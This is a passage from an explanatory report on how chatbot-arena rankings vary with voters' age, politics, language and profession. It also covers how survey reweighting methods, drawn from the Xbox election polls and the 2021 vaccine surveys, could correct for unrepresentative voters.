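Rankings could differ widely by age. Among people aged 18 to 34, Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first in the United States and second in Britain. Among those aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in both countries.

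### How much of the disagreement could be chance

Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model. A win rate from that many votes has a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points, enough to move a model several places when its rivals are close. The shrinking reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. Comparing random groups of the same size would show how far ranks move by chance, but Petrova and colleagues don't report this comparison.

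The figures for politics and ethnicity offer a rough substitute, because those groups were about as large as the age groups. Even if chance caused all of the movement by ethnicity and politics, age would still stand out. The comparison is inexact because the method shrinks the age adjustments less, which lets more noise through. Magistral's fall is more convincing because it appears in both countries, although Petrova and colleagues picked it from 28 models as an illustration.

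It is much less certain whether politics or ethnicity divides voters more. An account of an earlier release, Prolific's *HUMAINE*, reports moderate disagreement between ethnic groups and low disagreement between political ones, the reverse of the later result. It also describes the group differences as too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. That is consistent with Gemini's overall lead, but in the later paper young Americans ranked Magistral first.

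Adding the three adjustments together assumes that age has the same effect whatever a person's politics or ethnicity. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption on tie rates. In the United States, the effects of age and politics added together almost exactly as assumed. In Britain, adding the effects of politics and ethnicity left about half of the variation between combinations unexplained, and one combination's tie rate was 8.5 points away from the expected rate. But some combinations had very few observations. Black supporters of Reform UK, for example, supplied only 26, so their tie rate has a margin of error of about 12 points.

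HUMAINE covers only two countries, and Petrova and colleagues didn't analyse gender, education or income. The participants had also signed up for paid online studies, so they may differ from other people of the same age, ethnicity and politics.

*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compares models on marketing ideas, gives results by gender. DeepSeek and Claude models were near the top for both men (n = 6,860) and women (n = 3,871). On the formula's original scale, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.47 for men, 0.49 for women and about 1.7 for non-binary respondents (n = 128). The paper attributes this larger gap mostly to sampling noise, which tends to make small groups look the most unusual. The same caution applies to the HUMAINE votes on which Khalaf and colleagues tested their robust lotteries, because the largest ethnic group had 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392.

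### Showdown: voters who work with an AI company

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena built into a chat application that Scale offers to contributors on Outlier, its platform for people who produce AI data. The application occasionally asks them to compare an answer from the model they are using with one from another model, without naming either, and they can decline. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) quotes a Scale product manager, who said that voting is unpaid and that contributors value the free access to leading models.

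Scale allows one account per person and knows much more about its voters than Arena's public logs reveal.

| Continent | Share of voters | Age | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 32.3% | 18–24 | 23.2% |
| North America | 25.0% | 25–34 | 35.0% |
| Europe | 20.4% | 35–44 | 22.0% |
| South America | 11.6% | 45–54 | 12.4% |
| Africa | 8.6% | 55 and over | 7.4% |
| Oceania | 2.1% | | |

According to the report, 88.6% of voters have a college degree, but its appendix shows that this includes the 32.0% in the "college" category, defined as people currently enrolled in a college or university. The other 56.6% either have finished a degree and work in a profession, or have completed or begun a doctorate or similar programme. Whichever figure is used, these voters are unusually young and educated.

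Scale's voters also cast fewer votes each than Arena's most active users. About 60% took part in three or fewer battles, and people with fewer than 20 battles cast 95.3% of all votes. In Arena's log from 2023–24, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes on unchanged models. Scale concludes that its voters are casual users, not enthusiasts. Its votes are spread widely enough that a few people can't dominate the ranking, but someone who contributes to an AI company's data platform may know far more about chatbots than the average person, however rarely they vote.

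Scale's voters, like Arena's, tended to prefer longer answers. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These figures don't isolate the effect of length, since better models may also write more. Voters also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the delay as a sign of more careful thought. When Scale adjusted for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth.

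### Showdown's rankings by group

Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, gives the leaders for different kinds of voter:

- **By continent:** ChatGPT led alone in Europe. It shared first place with Claude everywhere else, and Gemini joined them in Africa and Oceania.
- **By age:** ChatGPT led alone among people aged 30 to 50 and tied with Claude among those aged 18 to 30. All three tied among the over-50s.
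- **By language:** Gemini did better with people who didn't use English than with those who did.

Several of these results could appear even if every group had the same preferences. Scale lets models share a rank when their confidence intervals overlap, and a group with fewer votes has wider intervals. On the overall leaderboard, GPT-5 Chat scored 1,113, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1,094 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,060, with margins of error of 7 to 9 points.

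The three-way ties in Africa and Oceania are not evidence that Gemini is more popular there than elsewhere, because smaller numbers of voters could produce them. If Africans, who are 8.6% of users, cast 8.6% of the votes and voted exactly like everyone else, their margins of error would be 1/√0.086, or about 3.4, times as wide as the overall ones. GPT-5 Chat's interval would extend about 25 points down and Gemini's about 29 points up, just enough to close the 53-point gap between them. Oceania has a quarter as many users as Africa, so the intervals there would overlap easily.

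Europe had 20.4% of the votes, so its margins of error would be about 2.2 times as wide as the overall ones, and the 19-point gap between GPT-5 Chat and Claude should have produced a tie. Instead, GPT-5 Chat led alone there, so Europeans may have favoured it more than other voters did. With six continents to compare, though, one exception could be luck.

### PRISM: voters from many countries

An earlier study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), covered more countries with far fewer people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific in late 2023, including samples from the United States and Britain that roughly matched each country's census. They asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message,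 and the participant rated each answer on a slider. The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer so that length would influence the ratings less.

The rankings changed from region to region. Compared with its overall rank, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell seven places in Asia, Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. But when Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 100 participants, the scores of the top ten models overlapped so much that there was no clear order. The regions outside Britain and the United States had only about 900 participants combined, so each region's ranking must contain a good deal of the same noise.

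PRISM also measured what happens when only some people choose the model. Kirk and colleagues took the model that 100 randomly chosen participants liked best and checked how highly other people had rated it. In the American sample, 100 men tended to pick a model that the whole population liked less than the one 100 representative people picked. When 100 white participants chose, the population's average rating was slightly higher, but non-white participants were worse off.

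No model would have suited everyone. Even the model most popular among Americans was participants' first choice at most 45% of the time when it was one of the four on offer.

GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, and small open models such as Zephyr 7B did better. Arena's voters were a narrower group, but the conversations also differed, so either could have contributed. PRISM's participants discussed abortion, religion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, while Arena's visitors often asked for code. Zephyr did well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Participants also gave lower scores to refusals and, to a lesser extent, to phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", both of which a coding prompt would rarely provoke.

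### Voters who share a language

Language produces some of the largest differences between groups. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) divides Arena votes by the language family of the prompt and finds that the resulting rankings differ substantially more than rankings from random divisions of the votes. Five models at the top of the overall ranking moved by an average of 5 to 14 places, and Grok 4 fell to 52nd on prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

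The comparison with random divisions makes it unlikely that chance explains the overall pattern, though chance may explain much of an individual result like Grok 4's in a family with few votes. The pattern also doesn't show that Arabic speakers have different tastes, because a model may write worse Arabic than English.

In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) invited Basque speakers to an arena where they registered their education and proficiency and then compared models. About 1,680 people took part over 14 days and cast 12,890 votes. Most had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke Basque at a high or native level. They judged the content and the language quality of each pair of answers separately, and gave an overall verdict if the two judgements conflicted.

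| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Arena score for content | 1,183 | 1,150 |
| Arena score for language | 1,093 | 1,082 |
| Overall arena score | 1,188 | 1,153 |
| Average on nine Basque benchmarks | 81.5% | 85.5% |

The 11-point gap in language is within the margins of error, so GPT-4o's lead came mainly from the content of its answers rather than the quality of its Basque. Claude still scored higher on all nine benchmarks. Even well-educated, fluent voters can therefore rank two leading models differently from the benchmarks. Both models were much stronger than most of the others in the study, and across all the models, benchmark averages and votes had a rank correlation above 0.8.

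A dedicated arena can also collect enough votes in a minority language. The Basque arena had about 21 models and some 1,200 battles per model, far more than a general arena would collect for a language with few prompts. Sainz and colleagues offered prizes for activity to encourage voting, which attracted some people who voted carelessly or dishonestly to win. The team had to find and ban them, so registering voters does not guarantee careful votes.

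### Taste, prompts or missed errors

Suppose older voters favour Model A and younger voters favour Model B. The same votes could arise because the two groups like different kinds of answer, because they ask about different subjects and each model is better at some of them, or because one group notices errors that the other misses.

Different prompts can reverse a ranking without any difference in taste. Imagine that everyone, young or old, prefers Model A in 60% of conversations about health and 45% of conversations about anything else. If health makes up 60% of older people's conversations and 20% of younger people's, then Model A wins

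- 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 45% = 54% among older voters
- 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 45% = 48% among younger voters

People with different backgrounds ask about different things. In PRISM, older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones did. Kirk and colleagues tested many such links between identity and topic, and 11% were statistically significant, compared with the 1% or so expected by chance.

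However, different prompts can't explain all of the disagreement. Some PRISM participants happened to ask the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked, in nearly the same words, "Does God exist?" Kirk and colleagues found that people still preferred different answers when the question was the same. This is better evidence that tastes differ between individuals than that they differ between groups, because two people of the same age and religion can also disagree.

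HUMAINE can't separate the causes because participants chose their own topics, but its tie rates offer a hint. All age groups called ties about equally often on communication style (17–20%), but ties on task performance rose from 32% among the youngest to 39% among the oldest. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a model should do. Older people might also have missed more errors, or asked easier questions that both models answered well. Prolific has said it plans to study how topics and task difficulty interact with demographic differences. It could start with the existing data, because an AI model has already labelled every conversation by topic and complexity.

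### Whether professionals vote differently

Scale's data on occupations allow a more direct test. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, used 108,176 Showdown battles to test whether votes are easier to predict when each of 12 professions has its own ratings. Extra ratings always improve the fit a little, even if they capture only noise, so their measure of improvement would be about 209, give or take 40, if profession made no difference. It was 393, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. When they also adjusted for the topic of the prompt, it fell to 305, still well above 209.

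About half of the improvement beyond chance therefore disappeared once the formula included topic. The remainder could reflect taste, the ability to spot errors, or differences between prompts on the same broad topic. Prompt differences are a serious possibility because professionals ask harder questions in their own fields. Scale's classifier rated 61% of medical professionals' medical questions and 51% of legal professionals' legal questions as highly difficult.

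A significant test doesn't show that an effect is large. For fairly even battles, the improvement beyond chance is roughly

number of battles × 0.25 × (typical difference)²

where the difference is between a profession's gap between two models and the overall gap. Setting 108,176 × 0.25 × d² equal to 184 gives a d of 0.08 on the formula's original scale, or about 14 rating points. With the adjustment for topic, it is about 10 points. A difference of 14 points changes an even match to 52–48. That can reorder leading models but won't make a poor model look good. The true figure may be smaller, because the test treats each vote as independent, although many voters cast more than one.

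Some professions may differ more than this average. In 32,535 battles about coding, software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 entries higher than other professionals did. This may be because engineers are better at recognising good code, but they also asked different questions. They asked more often about servers, security and links between programs, and less often about spreadsheets and AI models.

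Arenas restricted to professionals have the same difficulty. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 votes on 12 models from 357 clinicians between March and November 2025. American clinicians had to prove they were licensed, and over 84% of the clinicians who gave their credentials were doctors. The clinicians ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking first, Gemini 2.5 Pro second and GPT-4o third. Each model had only about 260 votes, so its rating had a margin of error of roughly 40 points, and adjusting for style moved Gemini 2.5 Pro into first place.

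The clinicians' reasons for their votes are more informative than the ranking. They explained 153 votes, fewer than 10% of the total, and may have had different reasons for the rest. An AI model sorted the explanations. About a third mentioned depth and detail, and only about a fifth mentioned accuracy. Some clinicians clearly used their expertise. One rejected an answer that had misread a sign of Alzheimer's disease in a microscope image. But qualified voters also reward thoroughness and clear presentation, perhaps because both answers are often correct.

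*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is another specialist arena, in which researchers compare answers to questions about scientific literature. The first phase used 102 researchers with known backgrounds, and the arena has since collected more than 20,000 votes on 47 models. Both models in a battle receive the same excerpts from published papers. The site removes part of the effect of taste by stripping out bold text, bullet points and other formatting before anyone votes, though voters can still favour a longer answer.

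OpenAI's o3 was among the leaders in SciArena but ninth of 13 in Showdown. Researchers may value o3 more than Scale's contributors do, or o3 may be better at summarising papers than at everyday chat. Formatting may also have hurt o3 in Showdown, where it often answered in plain text, which Scale found that voters disliked. In SciArena, every answer was in plain text. Because the voters, tasks and formatting all differ, comparing the two leaderboards can't show which of these differences matters.

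### Designs that can tell the causes apart

| Design | What it can separate |
|---|---|
| Each group asks its own questions, as in HUMAINE, Showdown's group rankings and MedArena | Nothing. Taste, prompts and missed errors could all cause a difference. |
| Each group asks its own questions, and analysts adjust for topic, as in the study of professions | Part of the effect of prompts. Questions on the same topic can still differ. |
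| Different groups judge the same answers, as when Berkeley graduate students re-marked Arena battles | Prompts from the other two causes, because everyone sees the same ones. |
| Different groups judge the same answers, after experts have marked the errors in them | All three. |

The Berkeley check comes closest to the last design. On the whole, the students agreed with each other somewhat more often than with the voters, and Chiang and colleagues attributed most of that gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. But the students had a search engine and instructions to check facts, and ordinary voters given the same time and tools might have done nearly as well.

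A full test would give every group two kinds of answer pair. In one, both answers would be correct but differ in length, tone or layout, so any disagreement between groups would reflect taste. In the other, the answers would look alike but one would contain an error. If older voters chose the faulty answer more often than younger ones, a second trial could point out the error to a random half of each group. If missed errors had caused the gap, it should close among those told about the error.

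Such a test would need only about 770 votes from each group on each kind of pair for a five-point difference between two groups to exceed its margin of error. Every group in HUMAINE made more than twice that many comparisons.

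## What disclosing voter demographics could correct

If an arena recorded its voters' traits, statisticians could reweight the votes to correct for some of the differences between the voters and everyone else. Pollsters have long adjusted unrepresentative samples this way. The method worked very well on a poll of video-game players before the 2012 US election, but two huge surveys of vaccination in 2021 were badly wrong even after reweighting. Comparing these cases helps show what an arena would need to ask its voters.

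### What platforms publish now

Arena describes its voters only in general terms. A January 2026 copy of LMArena's *FAQ* lists AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and "everyday users", but gives no figures. A company profile, Built In Dublin's *Arena (arena.ai)*, mentions tens of millions of "builders, researchers, and creative professionals", which suggests a more specialised group. Design Arena, which ranks models by what they build, such as web apps, credits a "global community of voters".

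LMArena says it shares part of its voting data with researchers, including the prompts, the pairs of models and the results, but never personal information. Scale AI, by contrast, publishes the age, education, continent and language of Showdown's users (65% English, 9% Spanish and 4% Japanese, for example), but doesn't give outsiders the votes behind the rankings. Its percentages also count users rather than votes, so they don't show exactly how much each group influences the rankings.

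HUMAINE, Prolific's paid panel, is the most open of these platforms. Petrova and colleagues released an interactive leaderboard and a dataset that links votes to voters' demographic groups.

### Why millions of votes may be worth a few hundred

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error in a sample's average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

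Here f is the share of the population that takes part, σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, and ρ is the correlation between taking part and giving a particular answer. In a random sample ρ is close to zero, because a person's opinion doesn't affect whether the pollster picks them, but it can be larger when the sample is self-selected.

Suppose a billion people use chatbots, half of them prefer Model A and half prefer Model B, and 5 million of them vote once each. Then f is 0.005, the middle term is √199, or about 14.1, and σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.005,

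error = 0.005 × 14.1 × 0.5 = 0.035

Model A therefore gets 53.5% of the votes, a lead of about 25 rating points over an equally popular model. The usual margin of error would be only 0.04 percentage points, so the lead would look certain. A very small difference in turnout is enough to cause this, with about 5.4 of every 1,000 people who prefer A voting, compared with 4.6 of every 1,000 who prefer B.

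The formula also gives the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate:

effective sample size = f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ² = 1/199 × 40,000 ≈ 200

So 5 million votes would be about as accurate as 200 from randomly chosen users. The value of ρ is an assumption, but a realistic one for a self-selected sample. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for people's willingness to report that they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. He calculated that, with a correlation that size, answers from 2.3 million Americans would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

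Nobody knows what ρ is for Arena, and it can't be estimated from the votes because everyone in the data took part. Analysts can check a poll against the official election count, but no such count exists for people's preferences between models. The correlation probably also varies between pairs of models. It could be close to zero for two models with similar styles, and larger if one model writes long, heavily formatted answers and enthusiasts are more likely to enjoy them.

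Attracting more visitors of the same kind wouldn't reduce the error. If another 5 million people voted in the same proportions, A would still have 53.5%. Halving the difference in turnout would halve the error and raise the effective sample size from 200 to about 800. Reweighting tries to correct for that difference after people have voted.

### How reweighting works

The standard method is post-stratification, which gives each group the same weight in the result as it has in the population. Suppose an arena's voters fall into two groups:

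| | Share of votes | Share of all chatbot users | How often they prefer Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Group 2 | 30% | 70% | 35% |

Model A's share of the votes before and after reweighting is

- as cast: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 35% = 52.5%
- reweighted: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 35% = 42.5%

After reweighting, Model A goes from 17 rating points ahead to more than 50 behind. Each vote from Group 1 counts as 0.43 of a vote, and each vote from Group 2 counts as 2.33. These unequal weights make the result less precise, because it depends more heavily on fewer people. A result from 10,000 votes weighted this way is about as precise as one from 5,700 equally weighted votes.

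The calculation assumes that voters and non-voters in each group have the same preferences. Suppose this is true of Group 1, but Group 2's voters are unusual, and the group as a whole prefers A 45% of the time. The true figure is then 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 45%, or 49.5%. Reweighting puts the right model first but makes the estimate less accurate, because the original figure was 3 points too high and the reweighted one is 7 points too low.

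### HUMAINE's census adjustment

HUMAINE adjusts the models' strengths rather than individual votes. In their formula for a single voter, Petrova and colleagues replace the adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics with population averages weighted by group size. Without this step, every group within a trait would count equally, so white and Asian Americans would have the same influence even though the United States has about ten times as many white adults as Asian adults.

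The paper describes all of these weights as census data. But Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* that US census agencies are not allowed to ask about political preference, and that there is no definitive figure for how many Americans support each party. The American political shares must therefore come from another source, and the adjustment for politics is less certain than the one for age.

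Prolific recruited similar numbers of people from each of HUMAINE's 22 groups, so the result doesn't depend on a handful of votes from a rare group, as it can when an arena reweights whoever turns up. But HUMAINE can only correct for the traits it uses, and it doesn't adjust for education, which mattered a great deal in one of the vaccine surveys.

### The Xbox election polls

*Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, by Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, used a daily poll run on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. The poll collected 750,148 responses from 345,858 people, of whom 93% were men and 65% were aged 18 to 29. In the electorate, 47% were men and 19% were in that age group. The raw results pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

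The first time people took part, they gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and 2008 vote. These traits define 176,256 combinations, with about two respondents for each. That is far too few to estimate each combination separately, so Wang and colleagues used multilevel regression, which estimates the effect of every trait from the whole sample. The estimate for older women in Ohio, for example, also draws on the answers of other older people, other women and other Ohioans. The researchers then weighted the estimate for each combination by its share of the electorate, based on 2008 exit polls.

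The day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's share was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. The average error for individual states was 2.5 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, who rarely own an Xbox, the estimate was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll. The largest errors were in small groups such as liberal Republicans, where the exit poll was also unreliable.

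The method seems to have worked again in 2016. *Non-Representative Surveys* (Konitzer, Corbett-Davies and Rothschild, 2017) reports that a single adjusted poll was at least as accurate as averages of traditional polls, and far cheaper. Both papers appeared after the elections they covered, so knowing the results could have influenced the researchers' choice of methods. Still, an error of 0.6 points from such a skewed sample is strong evidence that reweighting can work.

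The Xbox data also show how a change in who responds can look like a change in opinion. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted for party as well as demographics and found that much of the movement in the polls came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans responded, and little from people changing their minds. Similarly, if a company's fans arrived at an arena in large numbers after a launch, the company's new model could gain rating points even if no one's preferences had changed.

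### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Bradley and colleagues compared three 2021 surveys of American adults with official records of how many people had received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine.

| | Facebook survey | Census Bureau survey | Axios–Ipsos poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of responses | 250,000 a week | 75,000 per round | 1,000 per round |
| How it reached people | Invitations on Facebook | Emails and text messages | A panel recruited by post |
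| Traits used in weighting | Age, gender, state and some undisclosed traits | Age, sex, state, education, race and household size | Age, gender, race, education, region, income, urban or rural area and, in most rounds, party |
| Overestimate by mid-May | 17 points | 14 points | 4 points |

The Facebook survey's weights didn't include education, so people without a university degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 percentage points. They were also less likely to have had a vaccine, which explains part of the error. But the Census Bureau survey adjusted for education and race, and its estimate was almost as bad. Bradley and colleagues suggest that both surveys had too few Republicans and rural residents, though neither survey recorded party.

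By April, even after weighting, the weekly Facebook sample of 250,000 people was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten. Its published margin of error was too small to see on a graph.

The Axios–Ipsos poll did better mainly because Ipsos recruited people from randomly drawn addresses and lent tablets to panel members without internet access. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round by age and gender alone, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. A small sample alone doesn't make a survey accurate, since two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys they examined also missed the official figure.

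These errors also affected rankings. In March 2021, the Facebook and Census Bureau surveys each put roughly a third of all pairs of states in the wrong order by vaccination rate. By May, the share had fallen to about one in eight.

Some comparisons were fairly accurate despite the bias. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found that the Facebook survey's typical error was 12.8 points for the share of people with a first dose, but only 0.7 points for the weekly change in that share. The survey also estimated that women were 5 points more likely than men to have had a dose, while the true gap was 7. If self-selection affects two groups in the same way, much of the bias cancels out when researchers compare them. But small errors in the same direction add up, so 0.7 points a week becomes about 10 points in 14 weeks.

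This suggests that the difference between an arena's younger and older voters could be more reliable than its overall ranking. If both groups are unusually keen on AI, the difference between them may still resemble the difference between younger and older ordinary users.

### Which traits an arena would need

Reweighting removes the bias if people with the same recorded traits have the same preferences whether or not they take part. The Xbox poll probably came close to meeting this condition because it recorded party and previous vote, which are excellent predictors of how someone will vote. A young Democrat with an Xbox is likely to vote like other young Democrats. The Facebook and Census Bureau surveys had no question that predicted vaccination nearly as well.

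Age, gender and ethnicity may be poor substitutes for the traits that bring people to an arena. Suppose AI enthusiasts are 90% of an arena's voters but 20% of all chatbot users, and that they prefer Model A 55% of the time, while other people prefer it 45% of the time. Model A gets 54% of the votes, though its true share among users is 47%. If every age group contains the same mix of enthusiasts and others, reweighting by age leaves A at 54%.

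It might be more useful to ask how often voters use chatbots, what they use them for, and which one they normally use. The last is the closest equivalent to a previous vote. Population figures for some of these traits already exist. In a poll reported in Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, about 35% of registered US voters had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Gemini. But such figures go out of date quickly. Between August and November of one year, Gemini's monthly users grew by about 30% and ChatGPT's by 5%.

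No one has yet shown that these questions would work for an arena. A good test would be to reweight Arena's votes by each set of traits and see which version comes closest to the votes of a random sample of chatbot users.

### Rare groups and false answers

Reweighting is least reliable for groups that rarely vote. Suppose people over 55 cast 2% of an arena's votes but make up 30% of the population it is meant to represent. Each of their votes would count 15 times, and 100,000 votes would be only as precise as 20,000 equally weighted ones. If 1,000 people compared two models, only about 20 would be over 55. The estimate of their preferences would have a margin of error of 22 percentage points, yet their votes would make up 30% of the weighted result.

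Multilevel regression reduces this problem by borrowing information from other voters, but it assumes that over-55s resemble those voters in most respects. An arena's operators may want to find out whether that is true, so recruiting more older people is safer.

Careless answers distort the results for small groups the most. In the same example, suppose 2% of the younger voters select "over 55" by mistake. Because there are 49 times as many younger voters as older ones, nearly half of the votes in the "over 55" group would then come from younger voters.

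Something like this may have happened to the Facebook survey in India. Facebook weighted the responses by age and gender, using people's profiles, but Yang and colleagues found that men still made up 66% of the weighted sample, compared with 52% of the adult population. They suspect that the profiles were often wrong, because people in India share phones and accounts, and some deliberately misstate their gender.

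Reweighting also gives people a reason to lie about their traits. In the example, a vote from someone over 55 counts 21 times as much as a younger person's, so anyone trying to rig the ranking would claim to be over 55. Asking voters for their traits before their first vote, as the Xbox poll did, stops them from changing their answers to suit a particular vote, but it wouldn't stop someone who arrived intending to cheat. Showdown's rule of one verified account per person offers some protection against people voting under several identities, but it would also make it harder for casual visitors to take part.

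### Privacy law and lost voters

Some of the traits used in HUMAINE are legally sensitive. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to information that reveals a person's ethnic origin or political opinions. A company generally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to collect it. LMArena's *Privacy Policy* already has a separate notice for European users, but asking voters about their politics would require more care than asking their age.

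Even with consent, there may be no population figures to adjust the votes to. France's census doesn't ask about ethnicity, and the US census doesn't ask about politics. An arena could start with age, country, occupation and chatbot use, which aren't usually protected categories. In HUMAINE, age divided voters more than ethnicity or politics did, so leaving out the most sensitive questions might not lose much.

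Extra questions will also drive some visitors away. Losing half of them at random would do little harm, because the margins of error would be only 1.4 times as wide. But people who dislike giving personal information may also prefer different models, and the results would be skewed if they left. An arena could measure both effects by asking a random tenth of visitors the questions and comparing how often they vote, and for which models, with the rest.

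Arena could find out who its voters are by surveying a small sample. It has more than 10 million visitors a month. If it asked one in 1,000 of them and 30% replied, it would have about 3,000 answers and a margin of error below 2 percentage points on each demographic group's share, though the people who reply may differ from those who don't.

A separate panel would avoid the need to ask visitors questions. HUMAINE paid £9 an hour for sessions that typically lasted 15 minutes, so a comparison cost about £2.25 in pay. At that rate, 1,000 people could compare two leading models for £2,250. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, or 22 rating points, which is too wide to confirm a seven-point lead but narrow enough to reveal a large bias in the public votes. The panel would need to be close to a random sample, which costs more than recruiting people who have already signed up for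 online studies. Meng's results support spending money this way, because a small, high-quality sample can deserve far more weight than a huge self-selected one.

### Which population should the ranking represent?

Before reweighting, someone has to decide whose preferences the ranking should reflect, because the votes don't determine which target population is right. In the two-group example, Model A wins if Group 1 makes up more than 60% of the target population, and loses otherwise.

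A census includes people who have never used a chatbot and perhaps never will. A ranking for current users would leave them out, but people who start using chatbots next year may differ from current users. Epoch AI notes that growth increasingly comes from outside the United States, so a ranking adjusted to American census figures would represent a shrinking share of users. The ranking could also count each person equally or count each conversation equally, which would give someone who uses a chatbot fifty times a day far more weight than an occasional user.

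A hospital choosing a model for its doctors needs to know which models doctors prefer on questions like the ones its own staff ask, which none of these averages measures. No single target population suits all of an arena's readers, but the arena could publish enough about its voters for readers to choose their own.

### Totals, group rankings and individual votes

How much readers can do depends on what the arena publishes about its voters.

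| What the arena publishes | What readers can do with it | What they still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's share of voters and votes | See how the voters differ from the population they care about | Work out how the ranking would change |
| Ratings for each group, with margins of error and numbers of votes | Look up their own group, or combine groups using their own weights | Adjust for combinations of traits, or for differences in what groups ask |
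| Individual votes with the voters' traits and prompts | Refit the ratings, choose other weights and compare groups on similar prompts | Correct for traits nobody recorded |

Demographic totals alone can show that the voters are unusual, but not which model benefits. In the two-group example, suppose readers know each group's share of the votes and of the population, and that A won 52.5% overall, but not how each group voted. If nobody in Group 2 chose A, then 75% of Group 1 must have, and A's reweighted share would be 22.5%. If everyone in Group 2 chose A, its reweighted share would be about 80%.

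Group ratings fill that gap if the arena publishes the actual figures. Shared ranks, like those on Showdown's leaderboard, aren't enough, because small groups produce more ties. Separate ratings by age and by country also can't be combined to show what older people in one country prefer, unless age has the same effect in every country.

Releasing individual votes with voters' traits would allow the most thorough checks but pose the greatest threat to privacy. The Xbox poll used combinations of traits so detailed that each had only about two respondents. Publishing traits in that much detail alongside prompts could identify voters, especially those who mention their employer or home town. LMArena currently releases prompts without traits. A release with both would need to group ages and places broadly and remove revealing prompts.

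An arena could also publish how often each model beat, lost to or tied with every other model among each group's votes. Readers could then fit their own ratings without seeing any conversations. The arena would have to merge or leave out the smallest groups, and readers couldn't check whether the groups' results differed because their prompts did. Researchers could study that question under a confidentiality agreement.

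### Who writes and marks static benchmarks

Static benchmarks have no voters, but people still decide what to ask and which answers to accept. Test writers have little influence over whether 25 is the right answer to an arithmetic question, but much more over whether the test includes arithmetic, which language it uses, and how hard it is. When people mark open-ended work such as legal advice, their standards affect the score directly, much as voters' tastes do in an arena.

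Suppose American doctors wrote 80% of the questions in a medical benchmark and Kenyan doctors wrote the rest.

| | American questions | Kenyan questions | Overall score | Score with the shares reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 70% | 82.0% | 73.0% |
| Model B | 80% | 78% | 79.6% | 78.4% |

Suppose Model A leads on a benchmark, but a clinic in Kenya would probably do better with Model B. If the benchmark's makers published each question writer's country, the clinic could reweight the existing results and find this out.

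But there is no obvious population of authors to match. The clinic wants questions that resemble its patients' problems, and an American malaria specialist might write better ones than a Kenyan heart surgeon. An author's country or profession is useful mainly as a clue to what the questions cover. If the makers can label the questions by disease or type of clinic, those labels are a better basis for reweighting.

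The most useful facts about the people who mark the answers are their qualifications, how many of them judged each answer, and how often they disagreed. Readers also need to know what counted as a disagreement, because the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions counted as disputed depended on how many objections it took to flag one. If an AI model does the marking, readers need to know which one, because AI judges tend to favour their own answers.

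Benchmark makers can disclose most of this more easily than arenas can, because they usually know who their authors and markers are, have often paid them, and can ask for their consent before the work starts. But a benchmark has far fewer authors and markers than an arena has voters, which makes individuals easier to identify from a few traits, so its makers may still have to group countries and professions together.
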